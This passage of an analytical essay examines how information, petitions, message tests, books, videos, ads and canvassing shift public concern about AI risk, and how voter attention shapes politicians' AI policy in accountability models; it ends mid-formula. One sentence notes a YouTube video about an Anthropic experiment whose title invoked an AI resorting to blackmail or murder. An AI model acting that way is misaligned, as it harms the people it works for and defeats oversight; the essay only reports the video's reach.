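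In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read either nothing or a short text about AI and the environment. The positive information was that AI can save energy, and the negative information was that AI uses as much energy as whole countries. Participants then rated AI's expected impact from −100 (negative) to 100 (positive).

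The good news raised the rating of AI's effect on the environment by 20.5 points, but it had no detectable effect on the rating for humanity in general (a rise of 1.8 points). The bad news lowered the environmental rating by 29.4 points and the rating for humanity by 10.5. Whether the text quoted a scientist or a journalist made little difference.

Brodeur and colleagues offer a possible explanation for this result, that the two texts differed in scope. The good news was about energy efficiency in buildings, while the bad news was about AI in general. A reader who learns that AI can run a heating system well has little reason to think better of AI's effect on humanity, so the result may not show that alarm spreads from one subject to another while reassurance does not. In the May 2024 experiment with mock news articles, an article on benefits did make readers more optimistic, but it covered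 the same areas as the questions that followed. Good news therefore seems able to lower people's concern if it is about what worries them.

News can also leave people's policy preferences almost unchanged. *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence* tested whether reading about technology's effect on jobs makes people favour regulation, especially if the story is about their own type of work. On average, people responded only modestly. Baobao Zhang found in an earlier series of studies, cited by Haslberger and colleagues, that information about automation changed what people believed about the risks without affecting the policies they wanted. So when information doesn't change people's policy preferences, they may still have believed it but not thought that the government should do anything differently.

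### Whether people who know more worry less

*What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review of surveys for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, concluded that people who understand more about AI are often more optimistic about it but can be more concerned about particular risks or uses. If knowledge does reduce fear in general, education about AI would lower concern slowly, because a single article adds only a little to what a person knows.

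Those two findings are compatible. A doctor who understands AI may expect it to improve diagnosis and also worry that it will be unreliable for some groups of patients. A survey finding that better-informed people want more regulation would not contradict the finding that they are more optimistic, because people can want rules for a technology they like. Whether knowledge appears to calm or alarm people depends partly on whether the researcher asks about AI as a whole, one danger or a law.

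Such correlations cannot show what would happen if people learned more. An invented example makes the problem concrete. Take 100 people who work in technology and 100 who do not. Suppose 80 of the technology workers know a lot about AI, compared with 20 of the others. Suppose also that 20% of technology workers and 60% of the others are worried, and that what they know makes no difference to this. The number of worried people would then be

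- among the 100 who know a lot, 80 × 0.2 + 20 × 0.6 = 28
- among the 100 who know little, 20 × 0.2 + 80 × 0.6 = 52.

Teaching everyone about AI would not reassure anyone, even though knowledge appears to reduce worry by 24 points. Researchers can adjust for occupation only if they have measured it, and income, personality and enthusiasm for gadgets could distort the comparison in the same way. The direction of cause is also uncertain, as in the German survey, where the people most interested in AI were the least likely to see it mainly as a risk.

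Another difficulty is that researchers often measure knowledge by asking people how much they know. In the experiment by Brodeur and colleagues, every text lowered people's ratings of how informed they were about AI and the environment, by about 4 to 5 points on a 100-point scale. Reading a little apparently made them realize how much they didn't know. If learning can lower self-ratings, surveys that rely on them may classify some better-informed people as less informed.

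A better test would randomly assign people to a short course on AI or on an unrelated subject, quiz them to check that they had learned something, and ask about their concern a few months later. The result would depend heavily on what the AI course taught. A course on how language models work and one on how they fail safety tests would both raise knowledge of AI, but there is no reason to expect them to affect concern equally.

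### What predicts a fall, a rise or no change

The anchoring formula can be extended to information that contains no number:

new concern = old concern + w × (danger implied by the information − old concern).

Concern should fall when the information implies less danger than the person already believed in, and rise when it implies more. It should stay the same when the information matches that belief or when w, the weight the person gives the information, is close to zero. This weight is likely to be low if the person distrusts the source, has heard the information before, or thinks it is about something else.

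This accounts for most of the results without a general rule that information calms or alarms people. An expert estimate of 5% should lower the concern of someone who had guessed 24%. A successful half-hour with ChatGPT should reassure people whose idea of AI came from worrying headlines. A warning should raise concern most among people who have not thought about the danger, which fits the larger rise among newcomers in Kestin and Soares's Harvard audience. An article about heating systems should not change concern about humanity's future, because it implies nothing about that future.

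An average can show no change because opposite effects cancel out, so a campaign that appears to have no effect may have reassured some people and frightened others. In the experiment by Haslberger and colleagues, ChatGPT appeared to have no overall effect on whether people feared losing their job to someone with better technological skills. But 13% of women had this fear without ChatGPT and 7% with it, while the figures for men were 8% and 10%.

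The formula is weak because it can explain almost any result after the fact. Nobody knows how much danger a rewritten email implies, so a fall in concern can always be taken as a sign that it implied little. Expert estimates allow a stricter test because the number is known in advance. Hearing it should make people who start below 5% more worried and people who start above 5% less worried. AI Impacts published its data, including each person's estimate before and after reading, so anyone could look for this pattern, but about 45 readers are too few to make it convincing.

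## Whether campaigns turn concern into action

People who become more worried about AI may still do nothing about it. Most experiments with warnings did not measure action, but *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) included a real petition that people could sign.

### The petition experiment

Between 10 October and 4 November 2024, Battiston and colleagues surveyed 11,418 adults online, with roughly equal numbers in the United States, Germany and Italy. They randomly assigned each person either to a control group that read nothing or to read one of three short statements by an invented politician about the effect of automation and AI on work. In the pessimistic statement, the politician predicted fewer jobs and lower wages, and promised to protect workers. In the optimistic one, the politician predicted new jobs and higher productivity,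 and promised to promote the technology. The balanced one included both predictions and both promises. Readers had to answer questions about their statement correctly before they could continue.

All participants then said whether they wanted politicians to intervene on automation and AI, and whether they would sign one of three Change.org petitions, each of which took the position of one of the statements. In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign a petition. The table shows how each statement changed these shares, in percentage points.

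| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Willing to sign any petition | Willing to sign the pessimistic petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +0.8, possibly zero | +0.9, possibly zero |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 | −1.4, possibly zero |
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 | −2.3 |

The pessimistic statement made people more likely to want political intervention but had no detectable effect on whether they would sign a petition. The true effect on signing plausibly lies between −1.7 and +3.3 points, so a modest rise is still possible.

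Reassurance may prevent action more effectively than warnings prompt it. The optimistic statement reduced willingness to sign the pessimistic petition, which 17% of the control group chose. Most of that reduction came from the American sample, where willingness fell 5.2 points. But the paper reports no significant differences between countries, so the contrast with Germany and Italy may be due to chance.

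Battiston and colleagues conclude in their abstract that politicising AI reduces mobilisation. The three statements reduced it by about 2 points on average, but the pessimistic one, which is the most like a warning, did not. In the introduction, they are more careful and limit the claim to statements that are not pessimistic.

The pessimistic statement did seem to mobilise people over 65, raising their willingness to sign the pessimistic petition by 7.7 points. Battiston and colleagues examined a dozen subgroups, so some apparent effects will be flukes, but this one is about four times its standard error (the typical size of a chance difference). Most people over 65 have no job to lose, so they were probably worried about other people's work.

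About a third of participants dropped out of the survey, some of them at the questions about the statements, which the control group was not asked. People who give up on a survey are probably less likely than others to sign petitions, so losing them should have made the groups that read a statement look more willing to sign. Dropouts are therefore unlikely to explain the falls in willingness to sign, but they could have made the pessimistic statement look slightly more effective than it was.

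Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of the participants again about two months later and found no remaining differences between the groups in the policies they wanted. Each group had about 750 people, so the margin of error on a difference was about 5 points, and the follow-up could have missed an effect of 3 or 4 points. Between the two surveys, Donald Trump won the American election and the German government fell, which may have made participants forget a short text about AI.

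None of the statements mentioned extinction or loss of human control. A warning about extinction might move more people to act because more is at stake, or fewer because they don't believe it. People might also respond differently to a scientist than to an invented politician.

### Saying and signing

Almost 43% of the whole sample said they would sign a petition, but only 320 people, or about 3%, signed one. That is roughly one in 15 of those who said they would.

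The survey itself probably caused some of the gap. The polling company did not allow a link to Change.org next to the question, so the link came at the end of a 15-minute survey. Some people may also have been reluctant to support a petition in public, even though Battiston and colleagues had added about 30 fake signatures to each one so that people would not worry about being identified. Others probably said yes because it required nothing of them.

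People who signed a petition chose the balanced one more often than people who said they would sign. Of those in the control group who were willing to sign, about 36% chose the balanced petition, 38% the pessimistic one and 27% the optimistic one. Of the actual signatures in the whole sample, 52% were for the balanced petition, 36% for the pessimistic one and 12% for the optimistic one. In the follow-up, people rated the balanced petition as the most politically correct, so some may have preferred it because others could see their choice.

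Battiston and colleagues could not link the signatures to the statements people had read, so the experiment shows how the statements affected what people said they would do, but not whether they affected what people did. Even with that link, 320 signatures would have been too few to detect a small effect. For example, if 2.8% of the control group and 3.8% of those who read the pessimistic statement had signed, the signing rate would have been about a third higher, but the margin of error on that one-point difference would have been about 0.9 points.

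The paper calculates that the same signing rate across the whole US population would produce 6.8 million signatures. To get them, a campaign would have to show the petition to every American individually, as the survey did with its participants. A real petition reaches mainly people who come across it or look for it.

Another weakness of counting signatures is that it measures action but not its cause. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 pause letter and its later call for a ban on superintelligence both attracted many signatures, but many signers were probably worried already. Battiston and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment on Change.org in which the number of existing signatures affected how well a petition did. Two equally persuasive petitions could therefore end up with very different totals because one had a better start.

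People can also overstate how much they act. In the follow-up, about half said they had become politically active on automation and AI or would in future, but most of them meant talking to family, friends and colleagues.

### Messages that people find mobilising

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* argues that campaigners should talk about jobs and children rather than extinction. It comes from three organisations that want stronger action on AI risk or help others to campaign: the Seismic Foundation (marketing specialists), Blue State (an agency) and the Centre for Future Generations (a think tank). On 20 and 21 October 2025 they tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

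Each participant answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the messages, and the participant picked the most and the least compelling as a reason to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. A simple way to score such choices is

score = (times picked as most compelling − times picked as least compelling) / times shown.

A message shown 100 times scores 0.25 if people choose it as the most compelling 40 times and the least compelling 15 times. It scores zero if they choose it equally often as the most and least compelling.

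Messages about jobs had the highest average score. Messages about children also did well, and their scores varied least from one message to another. Messages about existential risk had the lowest average. In the detailed results, they came fourth of six among 18- to 24-year-olds and last or second to last in most other demographic groups, although according to the abstract they came last in every group.

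In this test, a "mobilising" message is one that people judged more compelling than the others on the screen. Nobody had the chance to act, and there was no control group that answered questions without seeing the messages. The scores only compare the messages with each other, so one has to come last even if all 18 would work. The ranking would be the same if the jobs message led 3% of people to write to their representative and the extinction message led 2.9%, if the extinction message led nobody to write, or if none of the messages did.

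The petition experiment gives a reason to doubt that the winning theme, jobs, leads to action, because its pessimistic statement about jobs did not detectably raise willingness to sign. The focus groups in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* may explain this result, since participants cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected the danger to political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

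A message can also mobilise people for a cause other than the one its sponsor intended. A parent alarmed by a message about children and chatbots may campaign for age limits and stop once the government introduces them, though age limits do little to stop an AI system from escaping human control. If a message about jobs moved 3% of people to act, but only a third of them supported measures that also reduced the risk of catastrophe, it would do no more to reduce that risk than a message about extinction that moved 1%. A coalition built on concern about jobs could also split if stopping AI development risked causing a recession.

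*From Catastrophic to Concrete* accepts that such campaigns could stall at shallow measures, but argues that anger over a narrow harm can still produce broader rules, such as safety tests before release, independent audits and legal liability for developers. It compares AI to the environment, where separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy eventually became a single political agenda. Whether this would happen with AI depends on what campaigners ask for once people are paying attention. A ban on romantic chatbots for teenagers would address only a narrow harm, while a demand for independent testing could also help with broader risks.

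Average scores may also undervalue messages that strongly affect a few people. A small group that donates, volunteers and votes on AI could matter more than a large group that mildly prefers the message about jobs. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* acknowledges in a footnote that warnings of mortal danger moved people in the AI safety community to act, but suggests that these people are unusual. *Book Review*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) thinks the public is tired of messages tuned by focus groups, and might rise up against AI if someone stated the danger plainly. A better test would randomly assign people to receive either a tuned message or a plain warning, then count how many in each group contacted their representative.

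### Books and films

Real campaigns are harder to judge than experiments because campaigners and journalists usually report only how many people a campaign reached. That number does not show whether anyone changed their mind or took action.

MIRI treated *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as a campaign as well as a book. Its 2025 announcement, which has the same title, described the book as MIRI's major attempt to warn policymakers and the public. The publisher's description on Apple Books calls it an instant New York Times bestseller but gives no sales figure. MIRI also encouraged supporters to order early and offered two online events to those who did, so some of the early sales probably came from people who already agreed with the book.

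There is little evidence that the book changed opinions, since the survey at Soares's Harvard event measured the effect of a talk, not the book. In *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" release day!* (2025), MIRI invited readers to form discussion groups and offered help running them and possibly free copies. The number of groups would measure action, though only weakly if their members were already worried. MIRI could learn more by sending the book to a random half of the people who asked for a free copy and comparing the two halves a few months later.

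Films can reach people who would not buy a book about superintelligence. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) reported in April that the trailer for *The AI Doc*, a documentary about the danger from AI, had 5.8 million views on YouTube. Many of those viewers may not have seen the film, and the view count does not measure their opinions.

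*From Catastrophic to Concrete* argues that cinema can mobilise the public, citing earlier films including *An Inconvenient Truth*, about climate change, and *Cowspiracy*, about meat and the environment. But the studies it cites for these two films measured willingness to cut greenhouse gases and intention to eat less meat. As the Change.org petitions showed, the number of people willing to act can be many times the number who do.

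The paper also gives the example of *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, which seems to contradict the paper's view that warnings of mass death put people off. It argues that nuclear war was not abstract to viewers in 1983, because they had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered bombed cities from the Second World War. If this is right, films about an AI catastrophe will remain at a disadvantage until AI has done something comparably memorable.

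### Online video

Safety groups have started paying established video makers to talk about AI risk. The Future of Life Institute had funded 30 such projects by April 2026 and planned to spend $100,000 a month. An eight-week fellowship in Berkeley supported experienced creators who agreed to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society. The Philadelphia Inquirer also gave these viewing figures, three of them for ControlAI, a British nonprofit, and one for Species, a YouTube channel about AI safety:

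| Videos | Views |
|---|---|
| Everything on ControlAI's own channel in 2025 and 2026 | just over 8,000 |
| One paid collaboration between ControlAI and another video maker | 1.6 million |
| An episode of the science programme SciShow sponsored by ControlAI | 1.8 million |
| A Species video about an Anthropic experiment | 10 million |

Working with an established channel clearly increases reach, since one paid video had 200 times as many views as everything ControlAI had published itself. The wording of a title may matter too. The Species video did poorly until its maker, Drew Spartz, replaced "blackmail" with "murder" in the title. He changed the title for everyone at once, so YouTube might have started recommending the video for some other reason, but the improvement was large enough to make the title a plausible cause.

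View counts are weak evidence of persuasion. Even Hank Green, the YouTube star behind SciShow, said after an episode paid for by ControlAI that he leaned towards thinking it was "silly to think AI would kill us". He takes the opposing arguments seriously and wanted his audience to hear several perspectives.

Advocates have tried to measure the value of videos more carefully. According to *Rethinking the Impact of AI Safety Videos*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Austin Chen and Marcus Abramovitch ranked video makers by a measure that is basically

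impact = minutes watched × quality of audience × fidelity of message × alignment of message.

According to the essay, minutes watched are the wrong measure if the aim is to get people to act. If 100,000 people watch a ten-minute video, the total is a million minutes whether a thousand of them write to their representative or none do. The other three factors are judgements about the audience and the message, so they can't show whether a viewer's opinion changed.

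Some video makers believe that long videos lead to more action than short clips, and note that many people in AI safety first became interested through a long-form YouTube channel. They may be right, but their evidence covers only people who went on to act. Nobody can calculate how often the videos lead to action without knowing how many viewers did nothing.

A video can reach a large audience and still lead few people to act. Suppose 1.6 million different people watch a video, it raises the share willing to sign a petition by 3 percentage points, and one in 15 of these extra people signs. The video then makes 48,000 more people willing to sign and produces 3,200 signatures. The 3-point increase is optimistic, since the pessimistic statement in the petition experiment had an estimated effect of only 0.8 points.

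Opponents of these campaigns also make claims about their effects. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI who has since launched a political fundraising group, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' negative views of AI. If he is right, the campaigns worked, but people could also dislike AI for other reasons.

Action can also take forms campaigners don't want. After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home, OpenAI's Chris Lehane blamed inflammatory language from "doomers". An online account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but this does not show that the book caused the attack.

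### Advertising

The Future of Life Institute's advertising resembles what the message tests recommend. The campaign's launch focused on jobs, family life and children rather than large-scale risks. One advertisement praised the hands that built America and argued that machines cannot take pride in a day's work. Hardin (2026) announced in *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* that the institute could spend up to $8 million, starting in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. Cardinal & Pine's *NC ad campaign calls for AI regulations to protect what's human* (2026) put the spending in North Carolina at $1.2 million, on television, streaming and online advertisements.

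The Future of Life Institute's campaign website, *Protect what's human*, asks visitors to sign up for alerts and to tell family and friends about the need for action. Signing up is a small but real action that the institute can count. Conversations with friends are much harder to count, and they are what most people in the petition experiment's follow-up meant by being politically active.

The launch announcement gives no results, but pollsters could measure some because the campaign targets five states. They could ask the same questions before and after the advertisements in these states and in similar ones without them. The comparison would be imperfect because several of the five were already considering AI laws. Those states may have had more news about AI anyway, and their laws might have passed without the campaign. The institute could avoid this problem by choosing at random which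 local television markets get the advertisements first.

A campaign about children can lead to measures that may help families but do little about loss of control. In March 2026, for example, the institute announced a partnership with Florida state agencies to train crisis counsellors and create a form for reporting harm from AI companion apps.

AI companies and their backers have much more money for political advertising. By the end of June the two largest AI political committees had spent at least $44 million on congressional candidates, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026). But News Times' *I got crushed* (2026) reported that the two rival networks, one of which favours more regulation, had mostly avoided mentioning AI in their advertisements. They may have found that other issues win more votes. The network that opposes regulation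 also has a reason to avoid an issue on which most voters disagree with it.

The spending is poor evidence of whether advertisements change opinions about AI. An advertisement about immigration may affect AI policy by helping a candidate with friendly views on AI, without changing what anyone thinks about AI. The main exception to the networks' caution was a Democratic primary in Manhattan, where each side spent millions to support or oppose Alex Bores, a state legislator who had sponsored a bill on AI safety. Even there, the votes cannot show how well the messages about AI worked, because voters were also judging several well-known candidates on everything else.

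### Canvassing

Some people concerned about AI risk campaigned for Bores in person. One volunteer, who had canvassed for various candidates for about 160 hours since 2020, reported in the spring of 2026 that voters had become surprisingly open to talking about AI. The volunteer told voters that humanity could lose control of AI, then described Bores as a candidate who would hold companies responsible. About 90% of those who talked to the volunteer had the full conversation, a rate the volunteer had never seen with any other issue.

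The volunteer counted four to eight persuasive conversations an hour. They counted a conversation as persuasive if the voter took a leaflet or gave their name and postcode, and if they judged the voter at least 15% more likely to vote for Bores. Taking a leaflet is a tiny action that people often do to be polite. The 15% is the volunteer's guess, and the volunteer wanted Bores to win.

These reports come from people on one side, and there was no comparison group. The voters lived in a highly educated part of Manhattan, and those who stopped to talk were probably friendlier or more interested than those who walked past. Other volunteers had similar conversations, so the result is less likely to have depended on one person's charm, but they too were motivated by AI safety and spoke to the same kind of voter. The reports do suggest that canvassers can raise the subject without losing people's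 attention.

It is also unclear what voters were agreeing with. Readers of the volunteer's account suggested that most people take "losing control" of AI to mean that employers, companies and governments will use it in ways the public cannot influence. A voter who agrees that this is a danger may be angry about layoffs and never have considered extinction. Canvassers could find out by asking voters to explain the danger in their own words before explaining it themselves.

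A proper trial would randomly divide a list of voters in two. Canvassers would talk to one group about AI and to the other about an unrelated subject, so that both groups contained people willing to open the door. Some weeks later, pollsters with no apparent connection to the campaign would question both groups. A margin of error of 3 points on the difference between the groups would require answers from about 2,100 people in each. At six conversations an hour, that is about 700 hours of canvassing, even if everyone answers the later survey. Researchers could check public records for who had voted, but they would have to rely on people's own answers about which candidate they chose.

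## How voters' attention makes politicians accountable

Politicians care about petition signatures and worried poll answers mainly as clues about the next election. Economists and political scientists study this pressure with accountability models. In the basic version, an incumbent makes a decision, a voter may spend effort to learn whether it was right, and the voter then chooses between the incumbent and a challenger. The incumbent knows this in advance, so voters' attention can change a policy before anyone votes. Researchers built the models below to study other subjects, such as budgets and terrorism, so applying them to AI extends the original work.

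### A worked example

Suppose a voter thinks the incumbent has a 55% chance of being a good leader and the challenger has a 50% chance (all numbers here are invented). A good incumbent makes the right decision on AI safety 80% of the time, and a bad one 40% of the time. A voter who learns nothing re-elects the incumbent and has a 55% chance of getting a good leader.

If the voter finds out how the decision turned out, there are two possibilities:

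- The decision was right, with probability 0.55 × 0.8 + 0.45 × 0.4 = 0.62. The incumbent is then good with probability 0.44/0.62 ≈ 0.71, and the voter re-elects them.
- The decision was wrong, with probability 0.38. The incumbent is then good with probability 0.11/0.38 ≈ 0.29, and the voter prefers the challenger.

The chance of electing a good leader is now 0.62 × 0.71 + 0.38 × 0.50 = 0.63, a gain of 0.08. If S is the stake, meaning how much more a good leader is worth to the voter than a bad one, and c is the cost of learning, the voter should learn only if

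0.08 × S > c.

Learning must be worth more than 1 for a voter to bother with it. It is worth only 0.8 at a stake of 10, but 1.6 at a stake of 20. Salience can make this difference, because a voter who cares mostly about prices may have a stake of 10 in AI policy, then a stake of 20 once AI weighs more heavily in their vote. The incumbent then keeps the job only if they decide correctly about AI, whereas at a stake of 10 they win whatever they decide.

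Worry alone does not have this effect, because someone who fears AI but thinks no leader can do anything about it has a stake of zero.

The gain from learning also depends on how close the race is:

| Chance that the incumbent is good | Choice without learning | Gain from learning | Stake above which learning pays, at a cost of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | Challenger | 0.04 | 25 |
| 0.50 | Either | 0.10 | 10 |
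| 0.55 | Incumbent | 0.08 | 12.5 |
| 0.65 | Incumbent | 0.04 | 25 |
| 0.90 | Incumbent | 0 | No stake is enough |

If a voter initially gives the incumbent a 0.90 probability of being good, a wrong decision lowers it to 0.18/0.24 = 0.75, still well above the challenger's 0.50. Since no news about the decision would change the vote, learning about it doesn't help the voter choose, however much they care about AI.

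Voters' attention can also weaken their own reason to pay attention. If bad incumbents expect voters to check, they may try harder and get 60% of decisions right instead of 40%. A mistake is then weaker evidence about whether an incumbent is good, and the gain from learning falls from 0.08 to 0.035. A voter with a stake of 20 would stop checking, and bad incumbents would then have no reason to try harder. Voters would do better if they could promise in advance to check, but nothing forces them to keep that promise once the incumbent has made the decision.

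The example has one voter, whose vote always decides the result. In real elections a single vote rarely does, so people have little reason to learn about the issues, which is called rational ignorance. The model therefore fits real elections best where people learn for other reasons, as members of an issue public do, or where learning takes almost no effort. Balles, Matter and Stutzer (2025), in *The Political Economy of Attention*, distinguish attention that people direct towards a goal from attention that an event draws. A front-page story about an AI accident draws attention and reduces the effort of learning. If that effort falls from 1 to 0.5, a stake of 10 is enough.

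### Pandering

Voters often see what a politician did long before they can tell whether it worked. In 2001, Brandice Canes-Wrone, Michael Herron and Kenneth Shotts published a model of what politicians do in that situation. Its central idea is pandering, which Shotts described to Snyder (2011) as carrying out a policy that voters think is best for them when the politician knows another would be better.

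In *Voter Attention and Electoral Accountability*, Devdariani and Hirsch (2022) restate the model before extending it. Voters initially think that one of two policies, the popular one, is more likely to be right. Expert politicians know which policy is right, while less able ones have better information than voters but are sometimes wrong. All politicians want to choose correctly, but only while they hold office. In the simplest version, voters see which policy the politician chose but don't learn how it turned out before the election.

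An example with invented numbers shows why this leads to pandering. Suppose the popular policy is right 60% of the time and less able politicians have correct information 70% of the time. Experts choose the popular policy 60% of the time. Less able politicians who follow their information choose it only 54% of the time (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3), because they sometimes mistake a popular policy that is right for one that is wrong. Choosing the popular policy is therefore a slight sign of ability, which can be enough to decide a close race.

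Suppose a less able incumbent has information that favours the unpopular policy. That policy is right with probability 0.61, but choosing it means losing the election. The popular policy is right with probability 0.39 and brings another term. If a correct policy is worth 1 and the next term counts for 10% less than this one, that term is worth 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. Pandering therefore yields 0.39 + 0.63 = 1.02, compared with 0.61 for honesty.

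In the model, less able politicians pander only some of the time, because if they always chose the popular policy, choosing it would no longer be a sign of ability. They do not pander at all if their information is good enough, or if they are so far ahead or behind that their choice cannot change the vote. Experts never pander, because they want another term only to choose the correct policy in it, and that is not worth choosing the wrong one now.

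Snyder gives the example of Earl Warren, the governor of California, who faced a difficult re-election in 1950. Warren proposed a law requiring state employees to swear that they were not Communists, seven months after he had denounced a similar oath for university staff. Anti-Communist laws were popular in polls, and according to Shotts, Warren's later writings show that he knew the law violated the spirit of the First Amendment and would probably not work. The case illustrates pandering more than it proves it, because politicians may claim in their memoirs to have known better than they did at the time.

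Canes-Wrone and Shotts later examined 235 presidential budget proposals from 1972 to 1999. In Newswise's *Presidential Responsiveness in Election Year Politics*, they report that presidents with approval ratings well above or below average were the most willing to take unpopular positions. The model predicts this pattern, but taking unpopular positions can also lower a president's approval, which could explain part of the pattern.

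Better news coverage usually reduces pandering, but Ashworth and Shotts found an exception in a 2010 model. Voters in the model re-elect an incumbent who makes the popular choice unless someone proves it wrong, but re-elect one who makes the unpopular choice only if someone proves it right. Because even honest journalists make mistakes, a politician considering a sound but unpopular policy may abandon it for fear of mistaken criticism.

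Pandering on AI policy could lead to strict rules. Most Americans tell pollsters they want slower development and stricter regulation, so a politician who privately thinks a particular restriction is useless might still vote for it. The model does not determine which side is right.

### Voters who choose when to look

Devdariani and Hirsch let the voter pay to learn whether the policy was right after seeing which one the incumbent chose. The voter looks only for news that could change their vote. Someone who plans to re-elect the incumbent looks for failure, and someone who plans to replace the incumbent looks for success. For a voter who plans to re-elect,

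value of learning = S × P(failure) × (challenger's chance of being good − incumbent's chance of being good after a failure).

In the worked example, this is S × 0.38 × (0.50 − 0.29) = 0.08 × S, as before. For a voter who plans to replace the incumbent, the value is S multiplied by the chance of success and by the incumbent's advantage over the challenger after a success.

In the model, voters therefore pay the most attention when the candidates start level. That is when they are least sure how to vote, so what they learn is most likely to affect their choice.

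Unpopular policies also tend to get more attention than popular ones. If the incumbent is ahead, voters look for failure, and they think the unpopular policy is more likely to fail. If the incumbent is behind, voters look for success and pay more attention to the popular policy. This attention is weaker, because a failure shows that an incumbent is no expert, while a success could be luck. When the race is close, voters check popular policies for panderers and unpopular ones for experts. Panderers are harder to catch because a popular policy may be right by accident.

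Whether this attention improves policy depends on how much effort it takes. When learning about policies takes little effort, voters check every policy, and incumbents do best by following their own information. When it takes a great deal of effort, nobody checks, and politicians behave as in the 2001 model. In between, voters may check only unpopular policies, which can do harm.

If the less able incumbent from the last example had a comfortable lead, they would win with either policy when nobody checks, so they would have no reason to pander. If voters start checking only the unpopular policy, an incumbent who chooses it has a 39% chance of being found wrong and losing office, while one who chooses the popular policy has no such risk. Honesty then gains the incumbent 0.61 − 0.39 = 0.22 in this term but loses them 0.39 × 0.63 ≈ 0.25 in the next, which gives them a reason to pander. If their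 information were correct 75% of the time instead of 70%, honesty would gain them 0.33 and lose them 0.23, and they would stay honest.

Devdariani and Hirsch conclude that making information about government easier to get can leave voters worse off. This happens only when less able politicians are poorly informed and learning takes voters some effort but not a great deal. Policy on a new technology could easily meet both conditions. Making AI safety reports slightly easier to read might increase pandering, while making them very easy to read should reduce it.

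The 2001 model also included the opposite danger, called fake leadership. If unpopular policies automatically receive more scrutiny, a weak incumbent may choose one against their own judgement and hope to be proved right. Devdariani and Hirsch found that this never happens when voters decide for themselves what to check. Voters who expect to replace an incumbent look mainly at the popular policy, because it is more likely to succeed and change their minds. A weak incumbent who wants scrutiny therefore has no reason to choose the unpopular policy.

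### Policies for the people who are watching

The models so far have a single voter. In *Electoral Competition with Rationally Inattentive Voters*, Matějka and Tabellini study two candidates who promise policies to compete for many voters. Each voter decides how much attention to pay. The authors find that voters pay more attention when they have more at stake or are more uncertain, and less when information takes more effort to get. They assume probabilistic voting, which means a better promise raises a candidate's chance of winning someone's vote without guaranteeing it.

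A promise can win votes only from people who notice it, so candidates cater to attentive voters. Suppose a candidate can fund either a public service worth $10 to each of a million voters or a subsidy worth $2,000 to each of a thousand. The service is worth $10 million in total and the subsidy $2 million. But if 2% of the million notice the service and 90% of the thousand notice the subsidy, the benefits noticed are $200,000 and $1.8 million, so a candidate who wants votes chooses the subsidy.

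Matějka and Tabellini find that small groups and people with extreme preferences gain influence in this way, that divisive issues attract the most attention, and that governments spend too little on public goods. More detailed information makes these problems worse, presumably because it lets people follow only what affects them.

Lower existential risk is a public good, since it benefits everyone whether or not they contributed to it. The model predicts that candidates will neglect it in favour of policies that matter a great deal to a few people, such as tax breaks for AI companies or limits on data centres near particular towns. But it also predicts that small groups of worried citizens will have more influence than their size suggests, provided that they base their votes on AI policy. Which group wins depends on how large and attentive each one is, so predicting the outcome requires data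 on both.

In most of these models, the salience of an issue to voters is fixed, but politicians try to change it. *On the Heresthetics of Salience* (Ianni, Katsimi and Marreiros, 2026) models an election in which candidates compete over the criteria voters use to judge them. An incumbent with a poor record on AI could then improve it or try to shift voters' attention to another issue.

### When salience makes policy worse

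Bocconi University's *Fear of Losing Votes Pushes Democracy to Losing Itself* describes a model by Livio Di Lonardo and Tiberiu Dragu in which greater salience moves policy further from what voters want. This is the opposite of what we would expect if salience made politicians more accountable. Di Lonardo and Dragu apply the model to counterterrorism, where nearly everyone wants the same result and voters judge politicians by whether they deliver it.

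In the model, the incumbent and the voter place the same value on security and on liberties, and differ only in that the incumbent also wants to be re-elected. The voter sees whether an attack happens but not which security measures the incumbent took, and treats an attack as a sign of incompetence.

Suppose an attack would do 1,000 units of harm and each security measure cuts its probability by one percentage point, so each measure prevents 10 units of expected harm. The first measure does 1 unit of harm to liberty, the second does 2, and so on, so the voter wants 10 measures. Suppose also that the incumbent values re-election at 2,000 units and an attack would lower their chance of it by 10 percentage points. The incumbent's loss from an attack is then 1,000 + 0.10 × 2,000 = 1,200 units, and they adopt 12 measures. If security becomes more salient and an attack would lower that chance by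 30 points, the loss rises to 1,600 and the incumbent adopts 16 measures, though the voter still wants 10.

The result depends on two assumptions that may not hold for AI. One is that voters cannot see the policy. Counterterrorism is largely secret, whereas a law that requires safety tests is public, although few people will read it. The other is that a policy is no more of a burden to politicians than to voters. Di Lonardo and Dragu acknowledge that if it is a greater burden to politicians, salience may instead push them towards what voters want. This applies to a politician who expects AI companies to fund an opponent after a vote for regulation, so more salience could correct a policy that started out too weak.

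### Prevention that looks like neglect

All these models assume that voters can eventually see some difference between good and bad decisions. Policy against rare disasters often violates this assumption. One government may pay for careful testing of AI systems while another does nothing, and both may reach the next election without a catastrophe.

In the worked example, suppose the voter sees "no catastrophe" under good and bad incumbents alike. The incumbent was good with probability 0.55 before the voter looked and still is afterwards. The gain from learning is therefore zero, and the condition for learning becomes

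0 × S > c,

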